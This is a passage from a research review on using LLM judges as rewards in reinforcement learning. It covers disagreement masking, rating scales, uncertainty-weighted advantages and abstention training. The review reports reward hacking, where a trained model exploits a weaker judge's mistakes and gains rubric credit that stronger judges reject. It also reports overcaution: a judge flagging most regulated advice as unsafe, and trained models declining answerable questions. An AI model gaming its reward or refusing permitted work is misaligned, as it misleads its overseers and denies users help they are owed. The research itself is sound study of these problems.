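For the last two changes, accuracy and training results broadly moved together, but ratings made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate while slightly improving the models it trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ties explain this. When a judge can only say yes or no, many responses in a group receive the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for preferring one over another. Ratings reduced the number of ties in all eight settings. The added distinctions between responses don't seem to be mere noise, since repeated ratings agreed more often than repeated yes-or-no verdicts in seven of the eight settings.

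Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which Zhang and colleagues measured. Changing the judge also made little difference. With yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B beat the 3-billion-parameter judge in seven of eight comparisons, but by only 0.011 on average.

A better judge may matter more in longer runs, because training has more time to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the medical rubric criteria for which a model had just begun to earn credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while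 the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving.

RaRE's runs stopped after 100 steps. In those runs, GPT-OSS-120B produced a slightly weaker model than GPT-4o-mini (0.322 against 0.339), though GPT-4o-mini was also the grader. A mask that removes the undeserved credit GPT-4o-mini gives might help much more over several hundred steps than it did over 100, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

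Even a strong judge can't make up for a rubric with gaps. In the same study of reward hacking, strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Two judges that follow the same incomplete rubric may agree about such responses, in which case a mask based on their disagreement would not remove them.

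Training runs are expensive, so many studies of judging omit them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) tests its judges by having them pick the best of eight creative responses in a knockout tournament, because a proper comparison would need several full training runs. The tournament shows whether a judge can pick a winner, but not what happens when a model is trained against that judge for hundreds of steps.

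The same gap affects work on down-weighting. *RewardUQ* (2026) cites six earlier papers that penalise uncertain rewards and two that filter them, mostly with reward models and not panels of prompted judges. A newer method comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they treat a wide range as a sign of noise. If S is the variance of the true rewards in a group and Nᵢ is the noise in the reward for response i, then

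advantage = S / (S + Nᵢ) × (reward − group average) / √S

In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer receives a reward of 8, and a bad long one, full of bold text and buzzwords, receives 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. If the reward model's uncertainty about the 20 is very high, the formula reduces the long answer's advantage almost to zero. When the noise is the same for every response, the formula multiplies the whole group's update by the square root of the share of variance that is real. This is the best weight derived in the previous section.

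Pan and colleagues seem to make an error when they convert the range to noise. For a bell curve, the conversion should use half the width of the range, but they use the full width, which makes the noise variance four times too large. The estimate of S would then fall to nearly zero in many groups, and the method would in effect drop those groups.

Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts scores. On UltraFeedback, for example, the predictions explained 79% of the variance in scores for the half of responses with the narrowest ranges, compared with 56% for a standard model on random halves. They leave broader tests of the trained models for future work. The ranges do identify unreliable scores, but Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that training will also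 improve.

### What masking can lose

In the bone-marrow case, DeepSeek's low rating was correct, but the mask removed the response because GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Liu and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen when only one judge detects a safety problem. The model then gets no signal against the unsafe response.

Masking the response can be better or worse than averaging its ratings, depending on the rewards of the other responses in the group. The two ratings average 3.475, for a reward of about 0.70. If the other seven responses each earned 0.80, averaging would discourage the bad response, and the mask would lose that signal. If they each earned 0.60, averaging would encourage the bad response, and the mask would prevent that. A developer could treat safety separately, for example by using the lowest rating for any criterion about harm, but low ratings from an overcautious judge,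 such as the one that marked most regulated advice as unsafe, would then override any higher ones.

The medical runs raise a safety concern, though it isn't specific to masking. On HealthBench prompts that describe a real emergency, all seven trained models in the paper's detailed breakdown scored lower than the untrained one. Scores fell by 0.034 with the full method, 0.011 with DeepSeek alone, and 0.049 with GPT-4o-mini alone.

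Liu and colleagues also tried to reuse the masked responses. They stored them and, 10, 20 or 50 steps later, scored each one by the change in the model's own probability of writing it. For the Gemini–DeepSeek pair, this lowered the result from 0.295 to between 0.248 and 0.284. But the new score came from the model in training, not from a better judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the masked responses were useless for training.

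Masking might also remove responses that could help the model learn to ask about unclear requests. HealthBench allows a rough check because it labels some prompts by whether they contain enough context, or enough information for a task such as writing a clinical note. The table shows each model's gain over the untrained model.

| Type of prompt | Number | DeepSeek alone | GPT-4o-mini alone | Full RaRE |
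|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough context | 207 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.113 |
| Not enough context | 158 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Enough information for the task | 214 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| Not enough information for the task | 168 | 0.115 | 0.123 | 0.103 |

RaRE had its largest advantage on prompts without enough context, where any harm from the mask should have appeared. On tasks without enough information, it did worse than either judge alone. Neither result is strong evidence by itself, because the groups of prompts are small and each result apparently comes from a single training run. Together they don't clearly show that the mask harmed the model's handling of unclear requests. A gate that dropped whole instructions could do more harm than RaRE, which still trained on most responses to most questions.

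### Rewarding a model for noticing what is missing

A developer can train on unclear requests, rather than discard them, by rewarding the model for recognising that they are unclear. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with GRPO. Most of the training questions were mathematical, and some lacked a fact needed to solve them. The main reward was as follows.

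| Question | Model abstains | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks information | 1 | – | 0 (any answer) |
| Complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Abstaining means saying that the question lacks information or that the model would need more to answer it. The penalty of −1 stops the model from abstaining on everything. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability u that something is missing, and would answer a complete question correctly with probability c. Abstaining earns 2u − 1 on average and answering earns (1 − u)c, so abstaining is better when

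u > (1 + c) / (2 + c)

If c is 0.9, the model should abstain once it is about 66% sure that something is missing. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure, but a developer could make the model more or less cautious by changing the penalty.

Before training, the models often answered questions even after identifying that information was missing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified missing information in its reasoning on 45.3% of incomplete questions but abstained on only 18.6%. Gu and colleagues therefore also developed a stricter method, Judge-Then-Solve, which requires the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. Training starts with 1,091 worked examples of this format, then adds rewards for following the format and for acting consistently with the decision. The tests covered mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis.

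| Model | Training | Abstained on incomplete questions | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | None | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Main reward only | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | None | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | Main reward only | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The main reward alone tripled or nearly tripled the abstention rate and lowered accuracy on complete questions by about 1.5 percentage points. Judge-Then-Solve added 36 points to the DeepSeek model's abstention rate but only 9 to Qwen's. It also lowered both models' accuracy by about 3 more points and made them decline 5% to 8% of the questions they could have answered. Prompting is a serious alternative to training. Telling the untrained models to check for missing information first brought abstention to 52.7%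 and 65.8%, although accuracy on complete questions fell by about 3 points.

Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. But the rise from 18.6% to 52.7% is far larger than any change in the masking experiments. A gate that removed every incomplete question would have left the models with no examples of when to abstain.

The method depends on knowing which questions are incomplete. That is easy for a mathematics problem with a number removed, because the original has exactly one answer and the altered version doesn't contain enough information to work one out. For ordinary requests, a developer would need human labels or a much better measure of ambiguity than those tested so far. Disagreement between judges would be a poor substitute. In RaRE's case, rewarding the model for abstaining on disputed questions would mostly teach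 it to abstain wherever GPT-4o-mini scored answers too high.

Abstaining is also a crude response to many unclear requests. Someone who writes "Make this report shorter for the board" would rather get a question about the length, or a draft that states its assumptions, than be told that the request lacks information. Rewarding those responses would require comparing the value of asking with the value of a good guess, and the table of rewards above includes neither.
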